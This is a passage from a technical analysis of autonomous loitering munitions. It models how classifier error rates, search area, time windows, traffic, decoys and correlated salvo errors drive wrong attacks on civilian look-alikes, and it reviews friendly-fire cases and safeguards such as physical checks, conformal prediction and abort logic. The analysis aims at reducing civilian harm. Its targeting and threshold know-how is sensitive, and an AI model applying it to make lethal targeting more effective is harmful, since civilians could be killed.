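where P_TR is again the probability that the classifier recognises a target it encounters. The last term is the probability that the munition misses the target, makes no mistake about the look-alikes and attacks nothing.

In Kish and colleagues' example, the sensor quality c is 100. The munition passes 50 look-alikes per unit of time and flies for half a unit, so N is 25. The threshold that gives the best chance of hitting the target recognises 72.3 percent of targets, which makes f about 2.5 percent. The munition then attacks the target with probability 0.535 and a look-alike with probability 0.318. If there were no target, it would attack a look-alike with probability 0.47.

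That is roughly 30,000 times the risk of an escape when the autopilot and monitor share no faults, and 300 times the risk when false satellite positions are the main cause of escapes. An army with this munition would gain almost nothing from a better geofence and would have to reduce f or N instead.

### Cutting the area

Suppose the planner keeps the same munition and threshold but cuts the searched area to a half or a tenth, and knows that the target is still inside. The formulas give:

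| Area searched | Expected look-alikes | Correct attack | Wrong attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Half | 12.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| One tenth | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Limits on area and time steeply reduce wrong attacks and make correct attacks more frequent, because the munition is less likely to be used up on a wrong object before it reaches its target. Raising the classifier's threshold works less well. To keep the probability of a wrong attack at or below 0.2 over the whole area, Kish and colleagues have to make the classifier so selective that the probability of a correct attack drops to 0.48.

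The improvement depends on knowing where the target is. If the planner draws a smaller box with no better idea of the target's position, half the area will contain the target only half the time. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, includes this as a separate factor, the probability that the target is within the search area at all. Applied to the same example, it changes the picture:

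| Area searched | Correct attack | Wrong attack | Wrong attacks per 100 correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.32 | 59 |
| Half, target known to be inside | 0.62 | 0.18 | 29 |
| Half, chosen blindly | 0.31 | 0.23 | 73 |
| One tenth, target known to be inside | 0.70 | 0.04 | 6 |
| One tenth, chosen blindly | 0.07 | 0.06 | 85 |

Reducing the search area or time without knowing where the targets are still makes each sortie safer, but mainly because the munition searches less ground. The risk of attacking the wrong object rises relative to the number of real targets hit, because a munition that cannot find its target can attack only look-alikes.

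An army may also respond to small boxes by sending more munitions. If ten munitions each search a tenth of the area, the one whose box contains the target will attack it with probability 0.70. The ten will make 0.59 wrong attacks on average, compared with 0.32 for a single munition searching the whole area. Limiting each munition to a small area therefore does little to reduce wrong attacks unless the rule also limits the total area that the operation searches.

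Area limits work best when the planner has a good but imperfect report of the target's position. Kish and colleagues model this with a munition that spirals outwards from the centre of a circle, where the target is most likely to be. The target's position has a standard deviation of half a distance unit. If the munition searches to a radius of 5 units, the probability of a correct attack is 0.615 and that of a wrong one is 0.385. Most of that circle is not worth searching, because the target is almost never there and look-alikes are everywhere. With the same threshold, their formulas give 0.57 for a correct attack and 0.25 for a wrong one at a radius of 1 unit, a twenty-fifth of the area, and 0.47 and 0.19 at 0.75 units. Keeping the full circle and using a fixed threshold to hold the probability of a wrong attack to 0.2 would reduce that of a correct attack to less than 0.06.

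### The rate of exchange

When fN is small, the probability of a wrong attack is close to fN, so the planner can offset an increase in one factor by reducing the other. For example, a classifier with ten times the error rate is about as safe in an area with a tenth as many look-alikes.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses similar reasoning to derive requirements for a neural network that recognises "No Entry" signs on airport taxiways. The network's allowed error rate is 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the rate to 2 in 10,000 per sign. Pai also assumes that nothing else in the scene could be mistaken for a sign, an assumption an army cannot make about tanks.

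To see how much testing the trade saves, suppose an army will accept one wrong attack in 1,000 sorties. The number of trials needed comes from the rule of three, which also gave the earlier figures of 300 and 3,000 trials. If n trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

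| Expected look-alikes per sortie | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00004 | 75,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.0004 | 7,500 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 750 |
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 1 | None |

Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to demonstrate failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 by realistic random testing. The required rate is below that in the first row and well above it in the third, so reducing look-alikes a hundredfold makes it practical to demonstrate the required rate by testing.

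Cutting the area alone may not lower the chance enough. If 25 look-alikes occupy a square 5 kilometres wide, a hundredth of that area is a square only 500 metres wide. With the 500-metre buffer calculated earlier for a small loitering munition, the authorised box would have to be 1.5 kilometres wide to leave that much room for searching. A planner can also look for emptier ground. Jacques points out that the rate of wrong attacks depends on the terrain as well as the classifier, and would be far lower when the target is a missile launcher in the desert than when it is a command van near a highway intersection.

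The last row of the table relies on containment alone. With 0.001 look-alikes per sortie, the classifier may attack everything it sees and still meet the requirement. But someone then has to show that no more than about one box in 1,000 contains a look-alike. By the rule of three, that means checking 3,000 comparable boxes without finding one, which is also the number of error-free trials needed to show that a classifier's error rate is at most 0.1 percent. Because the formula treats f and N alike, an army that reduces the evidence it needs about the classifier needs correspondingly more evidence about the ground.

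The same applies in the middle of the table. Suppose a classifier has passed 750 trials and the planner believes the box contains 0.25 look-alikes on average, but the true average is 25. The probability of a wrong attack is then about 9.5 percent, or 95 in 1,000 sorties. If such mistakes are to add no more than one wrong attack per 1,000 sorties, the planner can misjudge at most one box in 95. Demonstrating this would require checking about 285 boxes that planners had judged nearly empty and finding that all of them were.

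These checks are harder than classifier trials because engineers can replay recorded images as often as they like, but a box has to be checked at the place and hour of an attack. Kish and colleagues say that intelligence on the enemy's order of battle can supply the density of look-alikes. Rosario's *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (2007) uses the same model, also with 25 look-alikes, and takes the figure from "readily available" intelligence too. But an order of battle lists enemy units and their equipment, so it leaves out look-alikes such as tractors.

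Clustering makes a handful of surveys less informative. Under the Poisson model, 12 empty surveys support an average of no more than 0.25. But if 25 farm vehicles enter the box on one day in ten and none on the others, the true average is 2.5, and 12 surveys on randomly chosen days would still all find the box empty 28 percent of the time.

Combining evidence about f with evidence about N lowers confidence somewhat. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for this, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an army is 95 percent confident that f is below 0.004 and 95 percent confident that N is below 0.25, it can be at least 90 percent confident that the product is below 0.001. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining limits from the rule of three makes the result even more pessimistic, so the real confidence is likely to be above 90 percent if the evidence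 about f and N is unrelated.

### A different area, a different error rate

The exchange also assumes that f stays the same when the area changes. But f may change, because it is an average over the look-alikes that the weapon meets, and a smaller area may contain a different mix.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A test on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will give an accuracy of 94 percent, while a test with the proportions reversed will give 86 percent. Both calculations are correct, but only a test with the same mix of animals as the place of use predicts how the system will perform there.

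In an example from Jacques, a classifier mistakes three types of look-alike for targets 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. These types make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the look-alikes respectively, so f is 10 percent overall. If a planner cuts the area to a tenth and the remaining part contains only the third type, f doubles, and the risk falls to about a fifth of its original level instead of a tenth. A test result for f over a whole region may not hold for a box inside it, so an army that draws a new box for each attack may need to reweight its test results every time.

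### Traffic and the time window

So far the look-alikes have stood still. If vehicles also drive into the area at an average rate φ, and the munition notices each of them, the expected number of encounters is

N = αA + φT

where A is the area searched. The area limit acts on the first term and the time limit on the second.

Take a box of 4 square kilometres with 0.05 look-alikes per square kilometre and a road that brings in six an hour. A loitering munition that flies at 40 metres per second and sees a strip 500 metres wide needs 200 seconds to search the box once. With f at 0.004, the plans compare as follows:

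| Plan | Already there | Arriving | Wrong attacks per 1,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box, 10 minutes | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Half the box, including the road, 10 minutes | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Whole box, 4 minutes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Half the box, without the road, 10 minutes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Halving the area of the box barely lowers the risk if the road stays inside it. Shortening the window halves the risk, and moving the boundary to exclude the road removes most of it, so the boundary's position can matter more than the area it encloses. A window shorter than the 200 seconds needed for one full search also limits the first term, because the munition runs out of time before it has searched the whole box.

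Small areas also go out of date faster. If look-alikes move in random directions at speed u, they cross the boundary of a square with sides of length L at a rate of 4αuL/π. The number that arrive equals the number that the square normally contains after

t = πL / (4u)

An object moving in a straight line at 10 metres per second takes on average about six and a half minutes to cross a square 5 kilometres wide, but only 39 seconds to cross one 500 metres wide. If a reconnaissance flight finds the small square empty, the planner therefore still knows very little about what will be in it ten minutes later.

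A time limit can even be a reason to lower the classifier's threshold for attacking. Kish and colleagues calculate how a munition should adjust its threshold during the flight to maximise the chance of hitting a target that is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. With no cap on wrong attacks, the best threshold falls steadily until, some time before the flight ends, the munition attacks everything it meets, a tactic they call "go for broke". With a tight enough cap on the probability of a wrong attack, the best threshold is almost constant. An adjustable threshold gains at most 3.4 percent over a fixed one in this example, so an army would lose little by forbidding adjustments during the flight.

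### Old information

The expected number of look-alikes also depends on how old the target report is. A ship that travels at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour. That is a circle of about 707 square nautical miles. After a quarter of an hour, the circle covers about 177. The area grows with the square of the delay:

A = π(uτ)²

where u is the ship's speed and τ is the time since somebody last saw it. Suppose there is one merchant ship per 100 square nautical miles. A missile that searches the whole circle can expect to meet about seven of them after half an hour and fewer than two after a quarter of an hour. With f at 0.01 and no warship to attack, the probability of a wrong attack is 6.8 percent in the first case and 1.8 percent in the second.

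The planner can instead keep the area the same size, but the warship may have left it. Only look-alikes would then remain inside, as in the blindly chosen box. Merchant ships can also enter the area after the last check. At 15 knots, one that was 7 nautical miles outside can be inside half an hour later.

The delay starts at the last sighting, not at the launch. A missile takes six minutes to fly 60 nautical miles at 600 knots, and the ship can move 3 nautical miles in that time. If approval for the launch takes 24 minutes, most of the growth in the area where the ship could be happens before launch. A weapon's time window limits this growth only if the window starts at the sighting.

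### Repeated looks at the same object

In the model, the classifier labels each look-alike only once. A loitering munition circles, however, so its classifier may label the same parked tractor many times. If each of 20 passes has an independent 0.4 percent chance of a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label is 7.7 percent. It stays at 0.4 percent if every pass gives the same label.

A classifier's errors on different images of the same object are partly correlated. Pai notes that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so an error on one image will recur whenever that exact image does. A new angle or a passing cloud produces a different image and another chance of an error. Pai's method, which confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, assumes that the errors in those images are independent.

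On video, the risk of a false positive over a whole encounter can be much higher than the risk on a single frame. The Swedish test drone's detector takes 30 milliseconds per frame, so it processes about 330 frames in ten seconds. If each frame had an independent 0.4 percent chance of a false positive and one wrong frame were enough to trigger an attack, the munition would attack almost three in four of the look-alikes it watched for ten seconds. The containment calculation must therefore use the false-positive rate for a whole encounter, because a rate measured on single images can be far too low.

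Designers can reduce the problem by requiring the same classification in several frames. This helps if errors are independent from frame to frame, but does very little if the same tractor looks like a tank from every side. Because errors on the same object can be dependent, 300 frames of one tractor count as far fewer than 300 trials, and the 750 error-free trials in the table require 750 separately sampled look-alikes.

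### Errors that a whole salvo shares

If each munition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrong attack per sortie, the risk from a salvo depends on whether the munitions make the same errors. Fifty munitions with independent errors have a 4.9 percent chance of making at least one wrong attack, and if they do, it will almost always be just one. If they run the same software, meet the same objects and make exactly the same errors, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all fifty will make a wrong attack. The average is 0.05 wrong attacks per salvo in both cases, but identical errors create a risk of mass killing.

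Jacques shows that munitions' errors can be somewhat correlated even without identical software faults. In his example with three types of look-alike, the average chance of a wrong label is 0.1. If one munition has labelled a non-target as a target, the object is probably of a confusing type, and the chance that a second munition will make the same error rises to 0.145. If the first munition did not label it a target, the chance falls to 0.095. These figures assume that the munitions' errors are independent once the type is given. Copies of the same network that see an object from the same direction will probably agree more often than these figures imply.

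Correlated errors make it less effective to require a second munition to confirm the target before either attacks. If the errors were independent, both munitions would mislabel a look-alike with probability 0.01. The probability rises to 0.0145 with Jacques's correlation, and to 0.1, the same as for a single munition, if the two always agree. He recommends sending munitions along different paths or from different directions to reduce the overlap in their errors.

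Confirmation also prevents some correct attacks, because both munitions have to recognise the target. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) simulated groups of munitions and found that joint classification significantly reduced the rate of wrong attacks. But when that rate was already below 0.005 per square kilometre, munitions using joint classification killed fewer targets than independent munitions did. An army that has chosen a nearly empty area therefore has less reason to use confirmation, although confirmation would protect it there if its estimate of the number of look-alikes were wrong.

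A planner's mistake also affects every munition in a salvo. If the planner expects 0.25 look-alikes in the box but it contains 25, every munition that searches it faces the 9.5 percent risk. Fifty munitions would make almost five wrong attacks on average.

### An enemy who can change what is in the area

A Poisson model assumes that look-alikes are scattered at random, but Rosario's definition of false targets includes decoys, which an enemy places deliberately. A commander will naturally draw boxes around places where the enemy has something to defend, and decoys are most useful there.

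A single decoy can cancel the benefit of limits on area and time. In the box with 0.25 expected look-alikes, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.004 has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a wrong attack. If the enemy adds an inflatable tank that fools the classifier half the time, that chance rises to about one in two, unless the munition attacks a real target first. The 750 trials remain valid for the objects that the engineers tested, but those objects did not include this decoy.

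An attack on an inflatable tank kills nobody if nobody is nearby, and the attacker may accept the loss. The danger is greater if the enemy parks armoured vehicles beside civilian lorries or sends civilian traffic down a road that was empty during reconnaissance. Both raise the number of look-alikes even when the classifier, the geofence and the clock all work correctly. Once an enemy knows how the army chooses its boxes, past surveys are no longer a fair sample of future ones, so the rule of three can't support the claim that the next box is empty.

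## Does it help to allow only certain kinds of target?

An order to attack only tanks sounds stricter than a limit on area or time, because it names the thing that the weapon may hit. But a limit on target class can mean any of three rules:

- A label list contains the labels on which the weapon may act. The classifier labels the object, and the software permits an attack only if the label is on the list.
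- A physical check measures a property of the object without using the classifier, such as its length, speed, altitude or radar emissions. If the measurement does not fit the class, the weapon holds fire.
- A choice of class is a decision, made before launch, to use the weapon only against a kind of object that few civilian objects resemble.

A weapon can have all three. A munition sent against air-defence radars might require both the label "radar vehicle" and a radar signal from the same spot, and it would benefit because farms have no air-defence radars.

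### What a label list prevents

Suppose a classifier sorts vehicles into tanks, lorries and tractors. Out of 1,000 tractors, it labels 940 correctly, 50 as lorries and 10 as tanks. If the munition may attack both tanks and lorries, 60 of the tractors are at risk. Removing lorries from the list of permitted targets reduces that to 10. No list that includes tanks can reduce it further, because the classifier labels those 10 tractors as tanks.

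A label list stops attacks on an object from a forbidden class if the classifier assigns it to any forbidden class, even the wrong one. It does not stop an attack if the classifier mistakes the object for the permitted class.

The range of labels available to the classifier also matters. Jacques describes munitions that hold no template for some kinds of non-target. A munition without a bus template can label a bus only as one of its targets or as clutter. With the template, it could also label it as a bus. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, similarly calls training on non-target vehicles the surest way to reduce mistakes about them. The safest arrangement is to give the classifier many labels and allow the weapon to act on very few of them.

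### How many of the "tanks" are tractors?

Even a low error rate can produce many wrong labels when look-alikes outnumber targets. In an area with 2 tanks and 50 tractors, a classifier that recognises 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of tractors for tanks would, on average, label 1.8 tanks and 0.5 tractors as tanks. Over many such areas, about 22 percent of the objects labelled "tank" would be tractors.

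With M targets and N look-alikes in the area, the general formula is

share of wrong labels = fN / (fN + P_TR M)

where f is again the false-positive rate and P_TR the probability of recognising a target. The same classifier gives very different results in different places:

| What is in the area | Correct target labels | Wrong target labels | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tanks, 50 tractors | 1.8 | 0.5 | 22% |
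| 50 tractors, and 2 tanks in only one area in ten | 0.18 | 0.5 | 74% |
| 2 air-defence radars, 1 look-alike | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.6% |

The result in the last row is due entirely to the choice of class. To get the same result against tanks among 50 tractors, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.02 percent. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 15,000 error-free trials instead of 300.

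Restricting target types, as the ICRC proposes, can therefore greatly reduce the risk if the permitted types don't resemble anything civilian. It also rules out many targets that armies want to hit. Dougherty noted in 2005 that valuable targets had come to include pickup trucks and individual people. A fighter's pickup may be the same model as a farmer's, so no classifier based only on the vehicle can distinguish them.

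Dougherty's study also contains measurements of this problem. Independent evaluators tested several developers' algorithms on detailed radar images of 12 kinds of ground target and 15 other vehicles. With the threshold set to detect 90 percent of targets, the algorithms labelled half of the other vehicles as targets. With the threshold set to detect only 50 percent, they still mislabelled a tenth. At those rates, in a group of 2 tanks and 50 tractors, 93 percent of the vehicles labelled as tanks would be tractors in the first case and 83 percent in the second. The algorithms predate today's neural networks, which should do better, but Dougherty also criticized most developers for not examining how well their software rejected non-targets at all.

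### A Tornado labelled as a missile

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries were used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

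On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The criteria were "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's flight profile met them when it began its descent towards the airfield. Its IFF did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had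 about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. It also listed other causes, including the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the aircraft's route and the battery's poor communications.

This class limit consisted largely of physical checks, and the report does not suggest that Patriot measured the flight path wrongly. The criteria also fitted objects outside the class, such as a Tornado descending towards the battery without replying to IFF. IFF could not make up for this because it identifies only friends that reply. A missile does not reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a failed power supply, or a tractor, which has no transponder.

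The human crew was not much of an independent check either. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved it. A rule that the label must persist for some time can therefore help with a moving object.

The Defense Science Board's figures show the effect of the base rate. Patriots engaged 9 ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. They also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. In one of them, the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which is about 200 times lower than the error rate in the tractor example. Yet 2 of the 11 engagements, or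 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The board adds that 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate per observation could lead to such deaths.

People can make the same mistake without the software. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly F/A-18 fighters in the Red Sea and hit one of them. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the crew had mistaken an aircraft for an incoming anti-ship cruise missile.

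### A gun that fired at chaff

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It has an automatic mode because a crew may have only seconds to react. Its target class is about as narrow as any weapon's, and few civilian objects on the open sea resemble an incoming missile.

On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions and launched chaff, reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account, the Phalanx malfunctioned and fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds struck the Missouri. One went through the outer metal and a guest cabin, and nobody was hurt.

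The accounts differ on when and why this happened. GulfLINK places it during a real attack, in which a British ship shot down an Iraqi missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after another ship had mistaken smoke from a burning oil well for signs of a missile launch. In that version, the Missouri launched chaff in response to the false alarm, the chaff drifted between the two ships, and the Phalanx locked on to it. In TWZ's account the gun responded to an object that met its criteria, whereas GulfLINK describes a fault. The difference matters to an engineer because only a fault could be repaired without changing the criteria.

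In either version, friendly forces created the look-alike themselves, so a survey of the area an hour earlier would not have found it. The attack on the chaff was harmless in itself, but the rounds that flew on were dangerous. A rule about what a weapon may aim at does not cover what lies behind the target, so a Phalanx in automatic mode needs a separate rule about directions in which it must not fire.

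### Why identity is hard to check independently

A trusted monitor works well when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as in the sorting example. Checking the label "tank" is as hard as producing it, because any device that can tell whether the label is correct can tell tanks from other things, so it is also a target classifier. The checker needs the same kind of evidence as the classifier it checks, and an army that had that evidence could use the checker to choose targets.

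*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should aim for the "safe use of AI" instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. That advice is easy to follow for limits on position and time, but harder when the safeguard must perceive the world, because the safeguard may then need machine learning as well.

A second classifier of unknown quality can still help, but how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, call the correlation between failures the key factor in the value of diverse components. They cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

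In the example with 2 tanks and 50 tractors, suppose that the munition attacks only if a second check agrees with the label, and that the check passes 90 percent of the tanks that the classifier has recognised. The result then depends on how many of the mislabelled tractors it passes:

| Mislabelled tractors that pass the check | Tanks cleared for attack | Tractors cleared for attack | Share that are tractors |
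|---|---|---|---|
| All (no second check) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 50% | 1.62 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 1% | 1.62 | 0.005 | 0.3% |

If a second classifier also mistook 1 percent of tractors for tanks, and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, it would give the result in the bottom row. If it repeated half of the first classifier's errors, the share would be 13 percent. Its overall error rate on tractors is the same in both cases, so testing the two classifiers separately cannot show how much their errors overlap.

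Engineers have to test the check on tractors that have already fooled the classifier, and such tractors are scarce. By the rule of three, engineers need 30 of them, and the check must reject all 30, to show that fewer than 10 percent pass. If the classifier is wrong about 1 percent of tractors, engineers need to run it on about 3,000 to find those 30. To show that fewer than 1 percent pass, they need to run it on about 30,000 tractors.

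There are good reasons to expect shared errors. If two networks learned from the same pictures, those pictures may not include tractors in snow. If they use the same camera, glare affects both. A good inflatable tank has the shape that both use to identify tanks. Using different sensors is more promising. Dougherty notes that the things on the ground that cause false alarms differ from one sensor to another, so combining sensors may reduce false alarms. But he also lists obstacles, such as aligning the two images, and says that nobody had yet quantified the benefit.

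### Simple physical checks

The most promising way to avoid shared errors is to measure something that requires no recognition, such as length. An object's length is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it spans in radians, so an object that spans 0.0035 radians at 1,000 metres is about 3.5 metres long. A tank's hull is about twice that length, so the munition can reject the object.

The distance has to come from an independent source, such as a laser rangefinder. If the munition inferred the distance from the expected size of the labelled class, as the Swedish test drone does, the calculated length would always fit the label, so the check could never catch a wrong label.

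Even a correct length may not help much, because the objects that fool a classifier tend to be the right size. In the tests Dougherty reports, the algorithms labelled 50 percent of all non-target vehicles as targets, but 90 percent of the target-sized ones. If half of the non-target vehicles were target-sized, they would account for 45 of the 50 wrong labels per 100 vehicles, and a perfect size check would have prevented only the other 5. Dougherty describes simple features such as dimensions as suitable for initial screening but potentially fragile and weak at telling targets apart.

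Speed and altitude have the same limitation. They easily distinguish a cruise missile from a tractor but, as the Tornado case shows, not always from an aircraft.

Radar emissions are more informative. An air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and a receiver can measure the frequency and timing of its pulses. The receiver doesn't use the image classifier's camera or training images, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Airports, ships and weather stations also have radars, but accepting only a narrow set of signals can exclude many of them. The check works only while the radar is on, and an enemy can put a cheap transmitter on something else. The weapon also has to confirm that the signal comes from the object in the picture and not from something next to it.

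### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A classifier trained on only three types of vehicle has to label an oil derrick as one of them. Engineers can add a rule that makes the weapon hold fire when an object is too different from the training examples.

One method uses the numbers that a neural network calculates just before it chooses a label. Engineers record these for many pictures of tanks and find their average, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how they vary together. For a new object with numbers x, the software calculates

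d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single number, d would be its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. With many numbers, d is a similar distance that also accounts for how they vary together. The weapon attacks only if d is below a threshold, which engineers might set so that 95 percent of known tanks pass.

The rule may catch the oil derrick, but it is less likely to catch a muddy tractor that the classifier labels "tank", because x comes from the same network. The tractor probably received that label because its numbers are close to those of tanks, in which case d is also small. In terms of the table above, a detector could reject most unfamiliar objects and still pass most of those the classifier had mislabeled as targets. It is also impossible to collect a fair sample of all unfamiliar objects to test the detector on.

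The rule also has a practical drawback. After a snowfall, real tanks may look unlike those in the training data, and the munition may not attack anything. That is safe, but it gives the army a reason to relax the threshold just when the training data is least relevant.

### Acting only when every plausible label permits it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single label with a set of plausible ones. A common version works like this:

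1. Engineers take n images that the classifier has not seen in training and whose correct labels they know. For each image they record the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. They choose α, the share of sets that may leave out the correct label, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is q.
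3. For a new object, the set contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 images and α at 1 percent, q is the 990th score. If q is 0.95, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 5 percent. An object that the classifier rates as 92 percent tank, 7 percent tractor and 1 percent lorry gets the set {tank, tractor}. An object rated as 98 percent tank, 1 percent tractor and 1 percent lorry gets {tank}.

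*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with a shield, a rule that blocks unsafe actions. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed for every member of the set. A weapon with this rule could attack the object with the set {tank} but not the one with {tank, tractor}. In a simulation of an aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position on a taxiway, the method reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield designed as if the network were always right.

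Sometimes no action is safe for every member of the set, leaving the aircraft "stuck". They suggest that a system that can abort or hand over to a human should do so then. This suits a weapon because it can nearly always hold fire, although the munition must still end its flight somewhere.

The mathematical guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier produces larger sets. This makes the method attractive for uncertified software. But the guarantee is an average over all objects, and it does not ensure that 99 percent of attacks will be correct. In the area with 2 tanks and 50 tractors, a 1 percent miss rate allows an average of 0.52 sets without the correct label. In the worst case, these are all tractors given the set {tank}, which is no better than the 0.5 wrong labels from the classifier alone.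 The real result may well be better, but that is not guaranteed.

Engineers can choose a smaller α, but this takes more data. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images to exclude any label, which is 9,999 images for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. With fewer images, every set has to contain every label, and the weapon never attacks. Engineers can also calibrate on tractors separately, so that the guarantee applies to tractors and not only to the mixture.

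The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. In practice, the weapon has to meet the same kinds of objects, in the same kinds of conditions, as those in the calibration images. New camouflage, a different season or region, or a change to the weapon can break this assumption. Dougherty mentions a programme that changed its sensor between development and production, after which recognition with the existing image library got worse. An enemy who places decoys breaks the assumption deliberately. The correct label must also be among the classifier's labels, or no set can contain it.

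If a change in the weather raises the miss rate from 1 to 20 percent, the calculation does not detect the increase. The weapon continues to produce small, confident sets calibrated for the earlier conditions. Conformal prediction therefore gives an uncertified classifier a known miss rate only where engineers have a fair sample of battlefield conditions, and the classifier is uncertified because they lack that sample.

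### A tank that is no longer a target

These checks all concern what an object is, but whether a weapon may attack it also depends on its status, such as who controls it and whether its crew is still fighting. A tank that has been captured or abandoned, or whose crew is surrendering, is still correctly labelled "tank".

GulfLINK's account of the 1991 Gulf War has several examples, all involving human crews. On 27 February, enemy fire hit a US Bradley armoured vehicle and killed its gunner. Hours after the survivors had left the Bradley, a US tank arrived in the dark and fired two rounds into it from about 50 metres. The Bradley was an armoured vehicle, as it appeared to be, but it was American and empty.

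Earlier that morning, soldiers from another Bradley had got out to round up about 20 Iraqi prisoners. US tanks from a neighbouring brigade mistook the Bradley for an enemy vehicle and opened fire, killing its driver and wounding others while the prisoners were close by. Limiting a munition to armoured vehicles would not have stopped it from attacking the Bradley, however accurate its classifier.

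More specific classes solve part of the problem. A classifier that distinguishes a Bradley from an Iraqi troop carrier could have protected both American vehicles. It would not help in Ukraine, where both sides use T-72 tanks, including captured ones. Friendly vehicles can carry transponders, though these can fail in the way that led to the loss of the Tornado. An enemy crew has no transponder to signal surrender. It may instead open the hatches, turn the gun away or climb out with raised hands. To recognise this, the munition would need a second classifier for human behaviour, trained on examples that are much rarer than pictures of tanks.

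## Can the weapon reliably stop when its time runs out or something goes wrong?

After a munition begins attacking a tank, the crew may surrender or a bus may pull up alongside. In such cases, the limits help only if the munition can still stop. Abort logic can make it drop the attack and resume searching, or end its flight and enter a safe state.

### The stages of an attack

Engineers can write abort logic as a sequence of states, each with a list of events that force the munition to stop. An illustrative version for a loitering munition might look like this:

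| State | What the munition is doing | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | Flying to the engagement area with the warhead unarmed | The operator's order, an uncertain position, or too little time left to search the area |
| Search | Flying a pattern inside the area with the classifier running | The end of the time window, a nearby boundary, an uncertain position, the operator's order or, if an operator must supervise, a lost link |
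| Candidate found | Tracking an object that the classifier has labelled as a permitted target | Any event that would stop a search, or a drop in the classifier's confidence |
| Committed | Diving at the object with the warhead armed | The same events, while there is still time to act on them |
| Past the point of no return | Too close for an abort to take effect | Nothing |

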